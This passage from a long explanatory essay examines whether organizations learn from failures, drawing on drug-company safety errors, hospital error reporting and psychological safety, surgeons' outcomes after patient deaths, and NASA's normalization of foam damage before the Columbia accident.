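An error was serious if it led a company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse approval, or led to a new boxed warning, the label's notice of the most severe side effects. Such events are uncommon for any single drug. NEJM Clinician reports that of 548 drugs approved from 1975 through 1999, 45 (8%) gained a boxed warning and 16 (3%) left the market. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in Three Drugs Found to Pose Safety Risks Post FDA Approval* reports safety risks in 32% of 222 drugs approved from 2001 through 2010, but it also counts safety notices to doctors and patients. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market.

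After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more, and published more scientific articles connected with new clinical trials. Haunschild and colleagues interpret patents as a sign of attention to innovation, and testing and articles as signs of attention to safety, so they conclude that a serious error shifts a company's attention from innovation toward safety. The effect then weakened, and companies drifted back toward innovation, which the researchers say leads to another serious error.

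They attribute the forgetting to staff turnover, reorganization, new executives and investor pressure, among other causes. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro says complacency is the most common cause. After a long period without serious errors, people begin to treat what used to worry them as normal, and the company resumes cutting costs. He also doubts that a company can give safety and innovation equal attention, and told the University of Texas at Austin that not one data point in the sample supported the idea.

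That conclusion seems too strong. Patents and trials show what a company is working on, but they don't directly show whether its drugs became safer. Some of the extra testing may have been required, since a company whose drug the FDA has rejected may have to run more trials before it can apply again. A company with many drugs on the market is also more likely to have a serious error, so the 48 companies may have differed in size from the rest to begin with. Eight years is also a short time to observe whether a drug company learns from a failure, forgets what it learned and fails again.

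Patenting also declined in both studies, but the researchers interpreted the decline differently. Khanna and colleagues found that companies produced fewer patents after small failures but that the remaining patents attracted more citations, so the companies seemed to be choosing their ideas better. Haunschild and colleagues found that companies applied for fewer patents after serious errors and took this to mean that they were focusing less on innovation. But a count of applications doesn't show whether a company stopped pursuing good ideas or only its weakest ones, so serious errors may have reduced innovation less than the decline suggests.

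### Whether companies choose projects for what they might learn

Sitkin wanted managers to plan trials for what they could learn from them. Frankel and colleagues tested whether drug companies choose projects this way. They call a drug candidate novel if its molecule differs from those of drugs that had already entered human trials, and incremental if it closely resembles one. A company can judge an incremental drug partly from what happened to its predecessor. It knows less about a novel drug, but by testing one it learns how to judge similar drugs later. In their model, the expected value of that learning to the company is:

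Value of learning = β × μ × α × Δ

Here β is the weight the company gives to future profits, and μ is the number of related drugs it expects to come along. α is the chance that the company, rather than a rival, gets to develop each one. Δ is the extra profit per related drug from screening out likely failures early. The company develops a novel drug if the expected profit from that drug plus the value of learning exceeds the cost of starting trials. Frankel and colleagues assume that learning alone is never worth that cost, but it can make trials worthwhile when a drug's sales prospects are mediocre.

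Nobody can observe the value of learning directly, so researchers inferred it from companies' choices. Companies that cared a lot about learning would accept novel drugs with lower expected sales. Novel drugs would then enter trials more often than incremental ones, and would earn less on average if approved. Companies that cared little about learning would demand higher expected sales from novel drugs to make up for the uncertainty, which would reverse both patterns.

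Among 17,630 drug candidates, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty was associated with a 5.7 percentage point lower chance of entering human trials, about 15% below the usual rate. But among approved drugs, the same increase was associated with about $108 million more in annual revenue.

One reason may be that rivals get much of the benefit, since about half the revenue from later, similar drugs went to other companies. In the late 1970s the Japanese company Sankyo was developing compactin, which lowered cholesterol in animals, but stopped because of adverse effects. Merck then developed a chemically similar drug, lovastatin, which in 1987 became the first approved statin. Companies also chose less novel drugs where they had more competitors, which fits the idea that they hold back when others will benefit from what they learn.

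Frankel and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. Novel drugs may have more extreme outcomes, with more failures and more blockbusters, so companies could apply the same standard to every drug and still produce both patterns. The researchers think this is less likely because it wouldn't explain why the patterns change with competition, unless novel drugs were also more extreme in crowded fields. They can't rule it out, since many early ideas never enter any database.

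There seems to be a lot to learn from unsuccessful drugs. Frankel and colleagues linked drugs that never won approval to similar later drugs earning over $16 billion a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for later drugs linked to approved ones. The first figure is larger only because there are so many unapproved drugs, and some of them were still in development. The $16 billion also isn't purely a return on failure. Merck, for example, largely drew on what had worked with compactin, which was that a drug of this kind could lower cholesterol.

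Alexander Frankel has suggested letting companies keep information about novel drugs private for longer, according to Chicago Booth's *Why New Drugs Are Worth Pursuing*. This might make companies more willing to try such drugs, but others would have to wait longer to learn from any failures, or repeat them.

### What small failures can replace

Small failures seem to help drug companies choose better research projects. Only serious errors have been seen to shift the companies' effort toward safety, and that shift faded. This somewhat supports the view, suggested by the rocket data, that larger failures change organizations more.

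But the two kinds of failure also concern different things. Scientists can learn from a lapsed patent that their company sees no future in an idea, but they learn almost nothing about whether a drug already on sale is hurting people. A fairer test of whether a failure's size matters would compare serious errors with minor safety problems, such as a cluster of mild side effects that doctors reported early, and check whether the minor problems ever led a company to test its drugs more.

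## Errors on hospital wards and in operating rooms

Small safety problems are easier to study on a hospital ward than at a drug company, because they happen many times a day and researchers can watch how people respond. Failures also escape notice more easily in hospitals than at launch sites. A nurse who gives the wrong drug may do no visible harm, and the hospital learns of the error only if someone notices it and speaks up.

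### Why better-led units recorded more errors

Edmondson (1996) expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors than badly led ones. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* opens with a heart surgery patient whose drip contained lidocaine, a drug for irregular heartbeat, instead of heparin, which prevents blood clots. An evening nurse noticed the mistake more than 24 hours after the patient was admitted, when at least six health professionals had already been responsible for the patient. Edmondson argues that failing to notice an error can matter as much as making it, so she wanted to know whether some teams are better at catching errors in time.

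Edmondson studied eight units at two urban teaching hospitals. Trained investigators, working independently of her, spent six months looking for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They counted errors that harmed a patient and errors that could have, and the rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. She also surveyed 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied.

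She found the opposite of what she expected. Units whose members thought highly of the nurse manager's coaching had more recorded errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings). Units whose members thought their own team performed well also had more recorded errors.

Edmondson's explanation for the higher recorded error rates in better-led units is that the number of recorded errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. To check this, she separated the errors by how investigators learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching. For errors that also appeared in patients' charts, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. If the better-led units had made more errors, the difference should have appeared in the charts too.

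A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or the survey, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old". Managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Since units in the same hospital differed this much, Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the climate was a feature of small work groups, typically of four to twenty people, rather than of the whole hospital.

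With only eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. A survey score for willingness to report correlated with the error rate at 0.55, which also fell short of significance. Edmondson acknowledges that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected. The open units may have made fewer errors than the others, but her data don't show it.

The study shows why the number of reported errors is a poor measure of safety. An administrator who rewarded hospital units for low counts would reward the units that hid their errors. The units that most need to improve may also report the least, so they would have the least information to improve with. The same problem arises when a regulator uses error counts to compare AI developers whose staff differ in how freely they raise concerns.

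### Measuring psychological safety

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) defined and measured "psychological safety", a term she hadn't yet used in 1996, for teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She collected questionnaires from 427 members of 51 teams and asked two or three managers outside each team to rate its learning and performance. The questionnaire measured psychological safety with seven statements, several of which came from earlier interviews with employees.

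She first had to show that psychological safety was a characteristic of teams and not just a matter of individual temperament. The intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the answers of people on the same team are, was 0.39, higher than for any other team characteristic in the study.

Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how often teams said they did things that help them learn, such as asking for help, admitting errors and experimenting. It accounted for 35% when the outside managers rated the teams' learning. The lower figure is more trustworthy because people who are happy with their team may rate it highly on everything. The managers also gave higher performance ratings to teams with more psychological safety, and the statistics suggested that these teams performed better because they learned more. Confidence in the team's ability added little once Edmondson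 took psychological safety into account.

She then visited seven of the teams that had learned the most or the least. Members of a team that stained furniture had once looked for faults in each other's work to retaliate, but now thanked anyone who pointed out a drip on a finished part. A publications team scored 3.9 on psychological safety, while two teams with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the publications team said that the leader didn't want to know when things went badly.

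All the teams worked for one company. Edmondson surveyed them only once, and she says the data can't establish cause and effect. The causation could run the other way, because a team that performs well has less reason to be hard on mistakes.

### How nurses worked around daily problems

Fear of punishment explains why people hide their own errors. But most of what goes wrong on a ward isn't the fault of the person who discovers it, so it should be easier to report. Tucker and Edmondson (2003) tested this in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* by observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours.

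The researchers saw 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for an entire shift. The other 166 were what they called problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, broken or late, or something got in the way of the task. Errors were probably more common than this count, because the researchers followed the nurses' point of view and people don't notice their own errors while making them.

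In 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue caring for the patient and took no further action. For example, a night-shift nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but the people who supplied the linen never learned that her unit had run out. The other unit was now short of linen too, so her fix may have created the same problem for someone else.

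Tucker and Edmondson call this first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving also involves trying to stop the problem from happening again. They counted a response as second-order even if the nurse only told someone who might do something about the problem, and even so only 7% of responses qualified. In one, an intensive care nurse had moved a sleeping two-year-old to the cancer ward in his specialized bed, which intensive care needed back. A nurse on the cancer ward returned the bed, then phoned the other nurse's manager so that it wouldn't happen again. She began the call by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

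The nurses worked hard. Nine of the ten whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. Tucker and Edmondson blame three features of hospitals that are usually considered strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for solving problems, so they solve them alone. Hospitals run their units efficiently, which leaves nurses no spare time to look for causes. And because hospitals encourage units to manage themselves, there is often no manager nearby with the authority to fix a problem in another department.

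Seven of nine nurses also said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle on their own. Asking for help could look like incompetence. In 42% of the problems, nurses who needed help asked someone they were close to instead of the person best able to correct the cause. One nurse said that if she took a small problem to her manager, the manager would tell her to solve it herself. Another said that nurses on her floor used to suggest changes but stopped because nobody listened.

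Each workaround takes little time, but the minutes add up. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures the hospital could have prevented, and Tucker and Edmondson estimate that these failures waste at least $256,000 of nursing time a year at a 200-bed hospital. In one case a patient spent an extra night in intensive care because a drug arrived late.

These failures met most of the five conditions for learning. The nurse knew at once that something was missing, the cause was usually simple, little was at stake, and the same problem was likely to come back. Psychological safety was in doubt, and so were what Dahlin and colleagues would call opportunity and ability, because the nurse had no time to investigate and no power over the department responsible. Even when the five conditions make learning possible, it may still be unlikely.

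The study also complicates Sitkin's argument that a small failure interrupts the routine and prompts people to look for the cause. The missing linen interrupted the nurse's work, but not the work of anyone who could have changed the supply. A small failure has to come to the attention of someone who can fix its cause, and a good workaround prevents that.

Tucker and Edmondson's study covered only 26 nurses, and a third of the observation took place at one small hospital. However, they chose the other eight hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing, so ordinary hospitals may well do worse. They recommend that managers be present on every shift, invite people to raise concerns, and act on what they hear. They think the ideal employee is a "noisy complainer" who fixes the immediate problem and then tells the manager and the supply department about it. They didn't test whether hospitals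 that follow this advice have fewer problems.

### Whether surgeons learn from their own failures

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, found that heart surgeons' results got worse after their own failures, even though a surgeon whose patient dies can't work around the failure and has a strong reason and the expertise to find the cause.

The study covered 6,516 bypass operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts from 1999 to 2009. In these operations, the surgeon works on a beating heart instead of stopping it. The technique was new in the late 1990s and demanded more dexterity, so surgeons had a lot to learn. About 3% of the patients died in the hospital, an average of fewer than three deaths per surgeon.

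The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how a surgeon's record affected the next patient's chance of dying, adjusting for the patient's age, illnesses and other risks. Their coefficients, converted into odds, mean that each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients raised the odds that the next patient would die by about 19%, and each survival lowered them by about 0.7%. Surgeons still improved with experience overall because survivals were so much more common than deaths.

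Each death among the patients of other surgeons at the same hospital lowered the odds by about 3.5%. This result is weaker because it is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Deaths at other hospitals made no detectable difference, which suggests surgeons learned from colleagues they worked with rather than from general news about the technique.

KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, which concerns the causes people assign to events. People tend to credit their own successes to effort and skill and blame their own failures on circumstances, but they do the reverse when judging others. A surgeon may therefore decide that a patient who died was too ill to save, and change nothing. A colleague who hears about the death is more likely to wonder what the surgeon did wrong, and to avoid doing it.

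This is plausible, but the records don't include surgeons' explanations for deaths, and KC and colleagues don't know whether surgeons were even aware when their colleagues' patients died. Surgeons with more failures could also have been getting sicker patients. The researchers found no relationship between a surgeon's past failures and the recorded risks of later patients, but some risks may not have been recorded. Like the rocket study, theirs relied on running counts of successes and failures, so its significance tests may be unreliable. Dahlin and colleagues describe the study as showing that surgeons' past failures improved their later results, which is the opposite of what KC and colleagues reported.

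Surgeons sometimes learned from their own failures, and they learned more if they also had many successes or if their colleagues had many failures. One explanation is that a surgeon with a good record feels less threatened by a death and can examine it more honestly. Colleagues' failures may also make it easier for surgeons to admit their own.

KC and colleagues also suggest a way to reconcile these results with learning at launch organizations. If a space program dismisses the manager responsible for a failed launch, the person least able to learn from the failure leaves and those who watched it stay. Larger failures are more likely to get someone dismissed, which might explain why launch organizations seemed to learn more from them. KC and colleagues call this speculation, and the launch data don't show who was dismissed. If the explanation is right, an organization can improve after a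 failure even if the people who caused it learn nothing.

### When surgeons stop improving

Lee and Park (2024) propose in *Giving up learning from failures?* that surgeons learn from their own failures, but only up to a point. An earlier version of the study, in Park's *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare* (2023), describes the theory and data in detail. It covers 307 surgeons who performed 177,574 bypass operations in California between 2003 and 2018, and 4,216 patients died after these operations.

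The theory uses Dahlin and colleagues' idea that people need both opportunity and motivation to learn. Each death gives a surgeon more opportunity to learn, because it adds information about what can go wrong. But repeated deaths are painful and make surgeons more likely to blame bad luck, so their motivation shrinks. Park assumes that the two multiply, so a surgeon who lacks either one learns nothing. Suppose opportunity starts at zero and rises by one point with each death, while motivation starts at ten and falls by one. Learning then rises from 9 (1 × 9) after one death to 25 (5 × 5) after five, and falls back to 9 (9 × 1) after nine.

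To test for such a curve, Park estimated an equation of this form:

log odds of survival = β₀ + β₁F + β₂F² + other factors

F is the number of the surgeon's patients who had died at that hospital, with older deaths counting for less. The left side covers patients in the next reporting period and is adjusted for how ill they were. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, survival rises with F until F = −β₁ / (2β₂) and then falls.

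Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that the estimated turning point came later for surgeons who had trained at elite hospitals, had a certificate of expertise, or spent most of their working time on patient care. Lee and Park think these surgeons were more confident in their ability to learn and so kept trying for longer. But nobody measured their confidence, and they may simply have been more skilled.

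The theory explains slower learning better than it explains worsening results. In the illustration above, a surgeon who has had nine patients die is still learning a little, so the survival rate should still be rising slowly. Park answers that surgical techniques and patients keep changing, while a surgeon who has stopped learning carries on in the old way. That could be true, but it is an additional assumption. Surgeons who have had many patients die have also usually been operating for longer, so age or fatigue might contribute to the decline.

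The California results are also hard to reconcile with those from Massachusetts. The Massachusetts surgeons averaged fewer than three deaths each, and the California surgeons nearly fourteen. If surgeons improve over their first failures, the Massachusetts surgeons should have been improving. One possible reason they weren't is that KC and colleagues counted only operations on a beating heart. The Massachusetts surgeons presumably also lost patients in conventional bypass surgery, so they may have been further along the curve than the study's count indicates.

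Both studies, however, found that surgeons' results improved as their colleagues' failures accumulated, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger in Park's study than in the Massachusetts one. Park also took some precautions against the problem Bennett and Snyder had raised with running counts, such as giving older deaths less weight.

Davis notes as a limitation that people whose failures are less serious may not lose motivation as quickly as surgeons do, since a patient's death is unusually distressing and sometimes beyond the surgeon's control. This favors small losses, because if distress stops people from learning, they should be able to learn from many more failures when each one is minor.

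### Experiments on tuning out

Some evidence suggests, however, that even trivial failures make people stop paying attention. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach reported five experiments with 1,674 participants. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, then learned whether they had been right or wrong. Both kinds of feedback contained the same information, because learning that one answer was wrong revealed that the other was right. Yet on a later test, participants remembered less from their failures than from their successes. In one version, which Eskreis-Winkler describes in *Oops!*, more than 300 telemarketers were given ten questions about customer service.

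In *You Think Failure Is Hard*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach give two reasons why people struggle to learn from failure. Failure hurts people's self-image, so they look away from it, much as investors check their accounts less often when the stock market falls. Failure is also harder to learn from, because people see what doesn't work and have to infer what does.

*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* argues that the main task's scoring could produce the same result without any difference in learning. Suppose that in both the success and failure groups, half the participants take in the feedback and the other half ignore it and repeat their first answer. Everyone in the success group gets the later question right, because their first answer was correct, but in the failure group only the half who paid attention do. The success group scores 100% and the failure group 50%, although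 both paid equal attention. The commentary also includes an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving participants any feedback.

In *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach defend the original experiment by arguing that its participants had no reason to think they should stick to their first intuition.

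Other researchers have since replicated the effect. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, found that it was weaker when they framed the stakes as a possible loss or gave participants corrective feedback. They suggest that in many real jobs people can't risk tuning out. *Learning from failure* (2024) describes six experiments with 1,306 participants, and failure feedback again harmed learning in the first three. These replications make it unlikely that the original result was a fluke, but any that scored answers in the same way would have the same weakness.

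The experiments also conflict with older research. Gok and Fyfe note in *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback* that decades of studies had suggested that feedback is better at correcting errors than at confirming right answers. The effect may depend on culture. *Do We Really Learn From Our Mistakes?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, mentions a study in which Japanese participants persisted longer after a failure than after a success.

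The experiments are most relevant to failures that nobody discusses afterwards, but they give managers a reason not to assume that people will learn from failure without help. Outsiders seem prone to that assumption. *The Failure Gap & Its Discontents* (McInroy, 2026) describes research by Eskreis-Winkler and others in which observers greatly overestimated how often people succeed after failing.

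### Whether psychological safety lowers standards

KC and colleagues suggest that psychological safety might help people learn from their failures if they ignore them because failure is threatening, but say it's unclear whether people who feel safe also reflect more on what they did wrong. A common objection is that people who feel safe will reflect less. Someone who expects no punishment for a mistake may take less care to avoid it, and colleagues may tolerate poor work to keep the atmosphere pleasant.

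Edmondson replies that this isn't what she means by psychological safety. In her 1999 paper, she distinguishes it from permissiveness and from a friendly, close-knit group, where people may keep quiet to avoid disagreement. Tucker and Edmondson add that managers needn't be especially warm, but they do need to admit their own errors and invite people to raise concerns. On this view, a team can be demanding about the work without punishing anyone for saying that something has gone wrong.

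This answers the objection as a matter of definition, but managers who try to create psychological safety could still end up with permissiveness. The furniture stainers are a counterexample, since they pointed out more defects when they felt safe. The nurse who phoned about the intensive care bed is another, since she insisted on a rule that most of her colleagues would not have enforced.

But a few examples can't show that the risk is small. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023) describes a nonlinear relationship between psychological safety and performance. If that's right, more safety wouldn't always bring the same benefit. The effect may also depend on the type of work. Speaking up is most valuable when nobody yet knows the right method, while care and consistency matter more in routine tasks.

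The hospital studies don't settle the question either, because none of them measured whether patients suffered less harm in units with more psychological safety. Reported errors can't show this, because the number should rise when people feel safer, even if they work just as carefully as before. Researchers would themselves have to count the errors they could find in patients' charts, in far more than eight units.

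## Space shuttle near misses that were counted as successes

Hospitals often fail to learn from small errors because nobody reports them. NASA's engineers, however, recorded the damage that falling debris did to returning space shuttles, starting with the first flight in 1981. Insulating foam from the fuel tank probably caused most of it. But foam had never destroyed a shuttle, and managers came to regard the damage as a repair job.

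On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Synopsis* (2003) that a piece of foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken open the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing.

### Twenty years of falling foam

The foam kept ice from forming on a tank full of extremely cold fuel. NASA's original rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because even light pressure from a thumbnail could mark parts of the shuttle's heat protection. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris on the first flight did so much damage that workers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Over the life of the program, shuttles returned with an average of 143 marks in their tiles.

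Some of the largest pieces came from the left "bipod ramp", a block of foam shaped by hand near the point where the shuttle was attached to the tank. The ramp lost foam on at least seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to check, including Columbia's last. NASA first saw this happen in 1983 and declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that someone had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. NASA closed the case after repairing the tiles, and the paperwork didn't mention correcting the loss of foam. The nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study also fixed only the immediate problem when they borrowed linen from another unit.

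NASA sometimes tried to prevent the damage as well as repair it. After a foam loss in 1990, engineers made small holes in the foam because they thought trapped gas was pushing pieces off. After unusually heavy damage on a 1997 flight, NASA tested a remedy over nine flights, but it didn't work. The cause was still uncertain when Columbia was lost.

The clearest warning came in 1988, when debris from the nose of a booster rocket hit the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate that protected an antenna. The commander, Robert Gibson, later told the board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through the shuttle.

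### What managers decided after the Atlantis strike

On October 7, 2002, Atlantis lost a piece of bipod foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches. The foam hit the ring that joined one of the boosters to the tank and left a dent 3 inches deep, but Atlantis landed safely. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers refused, and the board says this was the first major debris event that was not declared one.

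Instead, the managers asked the tank project to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5, although the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10. They later let the deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return. NASA had therefore decided to fly two more missions, the second of them Columbia's, before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

At a review on October 31, the manager of the tank project argued that the next shuttle was safe to fly. He said that foam had not seriously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights and, incorrectly, that nobody had changed the design of the ramp. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the same area would not lose foam again, partly because it included the right-hand ramp, where nobody had ever seen foam loss, and left out three earlier losses on the left. The board's count implies a chance closer to 90%.

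The tank project had said that foam was "not a safety-of-flight issue", meaning that it posed no threat. The review's participants instead called it an "accepted risk", meaning a threat they considered tolerable, but they required no change to the tank. A delay would have held up construction of the space station and kept its crew in orbit past a 180-day limit, and the board thinks that this schedule influenced managers.

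The next shuttle launched at night, so nobody knows whether it lost foam. Columbia followed in January. Because the Atlantis strike was not officially an anomaly, the rules didn't require anyone to discuss it before Columbia's launch, and the documents from the pre-launch review don't mention it. On the second day of the flight, NASA discovered that debris had hit Columbia. Managers decided against having the crew inspect the damage or requesting pictures from orbit. In 1988, mission control had asked the Atlantis crew to inspect their shuttle immediately.

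Two of the board's criticisms don't depend on its hindsight, which makes any warning look clearer than it was. The claim about the design was already false in October 2002, and managers already knew they were launching before the analysis was finished.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described a similar pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's boosters. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but after some flights engineers found that it had partly eroded some of them. They calculated that a ring could lose that much rubber and still work, so they accepted the damage. When later flights showed more erosion, they accepted that too. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and Challenger was destroyed.

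Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People treat each flight that survives a known flaw as evidence that the flaw is tolerable, so they widen the range of what they accept and judge the next problem against the wider range. In her account, NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's procedures, and each step seemed reasonable given the one before it. She didn't think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

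Investigators of the Columbia accident were repeatedly struck by the parallels with Challenger, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. NASA's vocabulary made recurring problems easier to dismiss. Engineers called a problem "in-family" if they had seen it before and believed they understood it, and by 1993 NASA was using the term to close cases of lost foam.

NASA saw foam damage on flight after flight and grew less curious about it. This fits poorly with the strategy of small losses, which treats repetition as useful because it helps people find a cause.

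### How people judge a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat a near miss as a success. Participants, who included students as well as NASA employees and contractors, each rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager who avoided failure by luck was rated about the same as the successful one, and the failed manager's ratings differed significantly from both.

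Participants seem to have rated managers on their results. If they had rated the decisions, the lucky manager should have lost points for taking a risk that could easily have ended the mission. Such a near miss is the spurious success that Dahlin and colleagues describe, and it can mislead the manager's superiors as well as the manager.

Dillon and Tinsley next tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, two groups read the same information about past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across their experiments, people who knew about near misses felt less at risk and chose the riskier option more often.

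Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This counts against an explanation they considered, that people were rationally treating a mission's survival as some evidence that the danger is small. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from quick associations and the estimate from following rules. A manager could therefore state the right probability at a review and still act as if it were lower.

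The effect also occurs outside spaceflight. ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011) describes a study in which people who had escaped harm by chance treated similar situations, such as hurricanes, as less dangerous. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) summarizes later work by the same researchers, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen. Some near misses lead people to take precautions instead, and Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) also set out to explain why in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*.

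Promotions may make the problem worse. In *Bold or reckless?*, respondents compared employees who took a risk that paid off with employees who avoided the risk. On a scale where 50% meant both were equally likely to be promoted, the average answer was 79% in favor of the risk-taker. The respondents were guessing about imaginary workplaces, but if they were roughly right, people who have been lucky will tend to make the larger decisions.

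### How much ten safe flights should count

Managers were justified in worrying somewhat less after each safe flight. The size of the justified reduction can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose engineers consider two possibilities equally likely. Either a large piece of foam can never destroy a shuttle, or one in ten shuttles that lose such a piece will be destroyed. They would then put the chance that a single foam loss destroys a shuttle at 5%, the average of 0% and 10%.

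Now suppose that ten shuttles lose foam and all of them land safely. If foam is harmless, this was certain to happen. If it is dangerous, the chance of ten safe landings was 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The probability that foam is dangerous is now:

(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.26

The danger from the next foam loss is therefore 26% of 10%, or 2.6%. The same calculation for other numbers of flights gives:

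| Safe flights with foam loss | Estimated danger from the next loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 44 | 0.1% |

So ten safe flights should roughly halve the engineers' estimate, and 44 should bring it down to one in a thousand. These results depend on the numbers, which are invented. If dangerous foam destroyed only one shuttle in a hundred, ten safe flights would lower the estimate only from 0.5% to 0.47%, because they would be very likely whether or not the foam was dangerous.

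NASA's managers went beyond this in two ways. First, they counted flights that are weak evidence about what happens when a large piece of foam comes off. The October presentation cited 112 flights without serious damage, but only three of them were known to have lost bipod foam. In the example, three safe flights lower the estimate only from 5% to 4.2%.

Second, they paid too little attention to how close some flights had come to disaster. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History* points out that on a simple pass/fail record, a program with several near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure. Madsen and Desai's launch statistics presumably count the 2002 Atlantis launch as a success.

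A near miss can be a reason to worry more. Suppose that after the ten safe flights, engineers find damage on the eleventh shuttle that is ten times as likely if foam is dangerous as if it is harmless. The probability that foam is dangerous rises from 26% to 78%, and the estimated danger from 2.6% to 7.8%, so this one inspection outweighs the ten safe flights. The missing tile in 1988 was arguably similar evidence about debris in general, although that debris wasn't foam.

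### Which near misses airlines learned from

Airlines study near misses closely, often using confidential reports from crews, which makes airlines a harder test of whether organizations inevitably fail to learn from near misses. They also need to learn from near misses because they have very few accidents. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, put the risk of flying on a US commercial airline at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Near misses are far more common, especially under the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, quoted by Georgetown University, which includes any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected" safety.

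Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they improved after near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). For example, Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They didn't look closely at a plane that rolled on the runway when it should have been standing still, because that had not yet caused an accident.

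This may be partly sensible, since an airline can't investigate everything and a kind of event that has already killed people is a reasonable place to start. Accidents are also so rare that it's hard to show statistically that attention to a rolling plane would have prevented anything. But an airline that waits for an accident before deciding which near misses matter will learn about each new danger too late. In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen recommends looking at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but now sees so often that it treats them as normal, which at NASA would have included foam.

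### Failures too small to count

Sitkin said that a small loss must be large enough to draw attention. The shuttle's foam losses show that this threshold can rise. NASA declared an anomaly when bipod foam came off in 1983, but not when foam came off the same place in 2002, mainly because the earlier losses had done so little harm. A long series of small failures can therefore make an organization less likely to learn from the next one.

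Leaders may be able to lower the limit again. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes a study by Dillon, Madsen and others of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. As with Edmondson's error counts, a higher number of recognized near misses doesn't show whether the missions became safer.

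An organization can also decide in advance what will count as a failure, as Sitkin's planned trials require. NASA had done this for foam by originally requiring that the tank shed no dangerous debris, and the first flight was a failure by that standard. The requirement formally remained in effect for the next 22 years, but managers judged the foam by whether the previous shuttle had returned safely.

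## Corporate acquisitions and simulated firms with slow, unclear feedback

Managers who buy other companies often can't tell, even years later, whether the purchase was a good idea. The acquired company's accounts are merged into the buyer's, and the buyer's profits also depend on interest rates, competitors and its other decisions. Acquisitions therefore lack fast feedback and a clear cause, two of the five conditions for learning, but managers can still draw firm conclusions from them.

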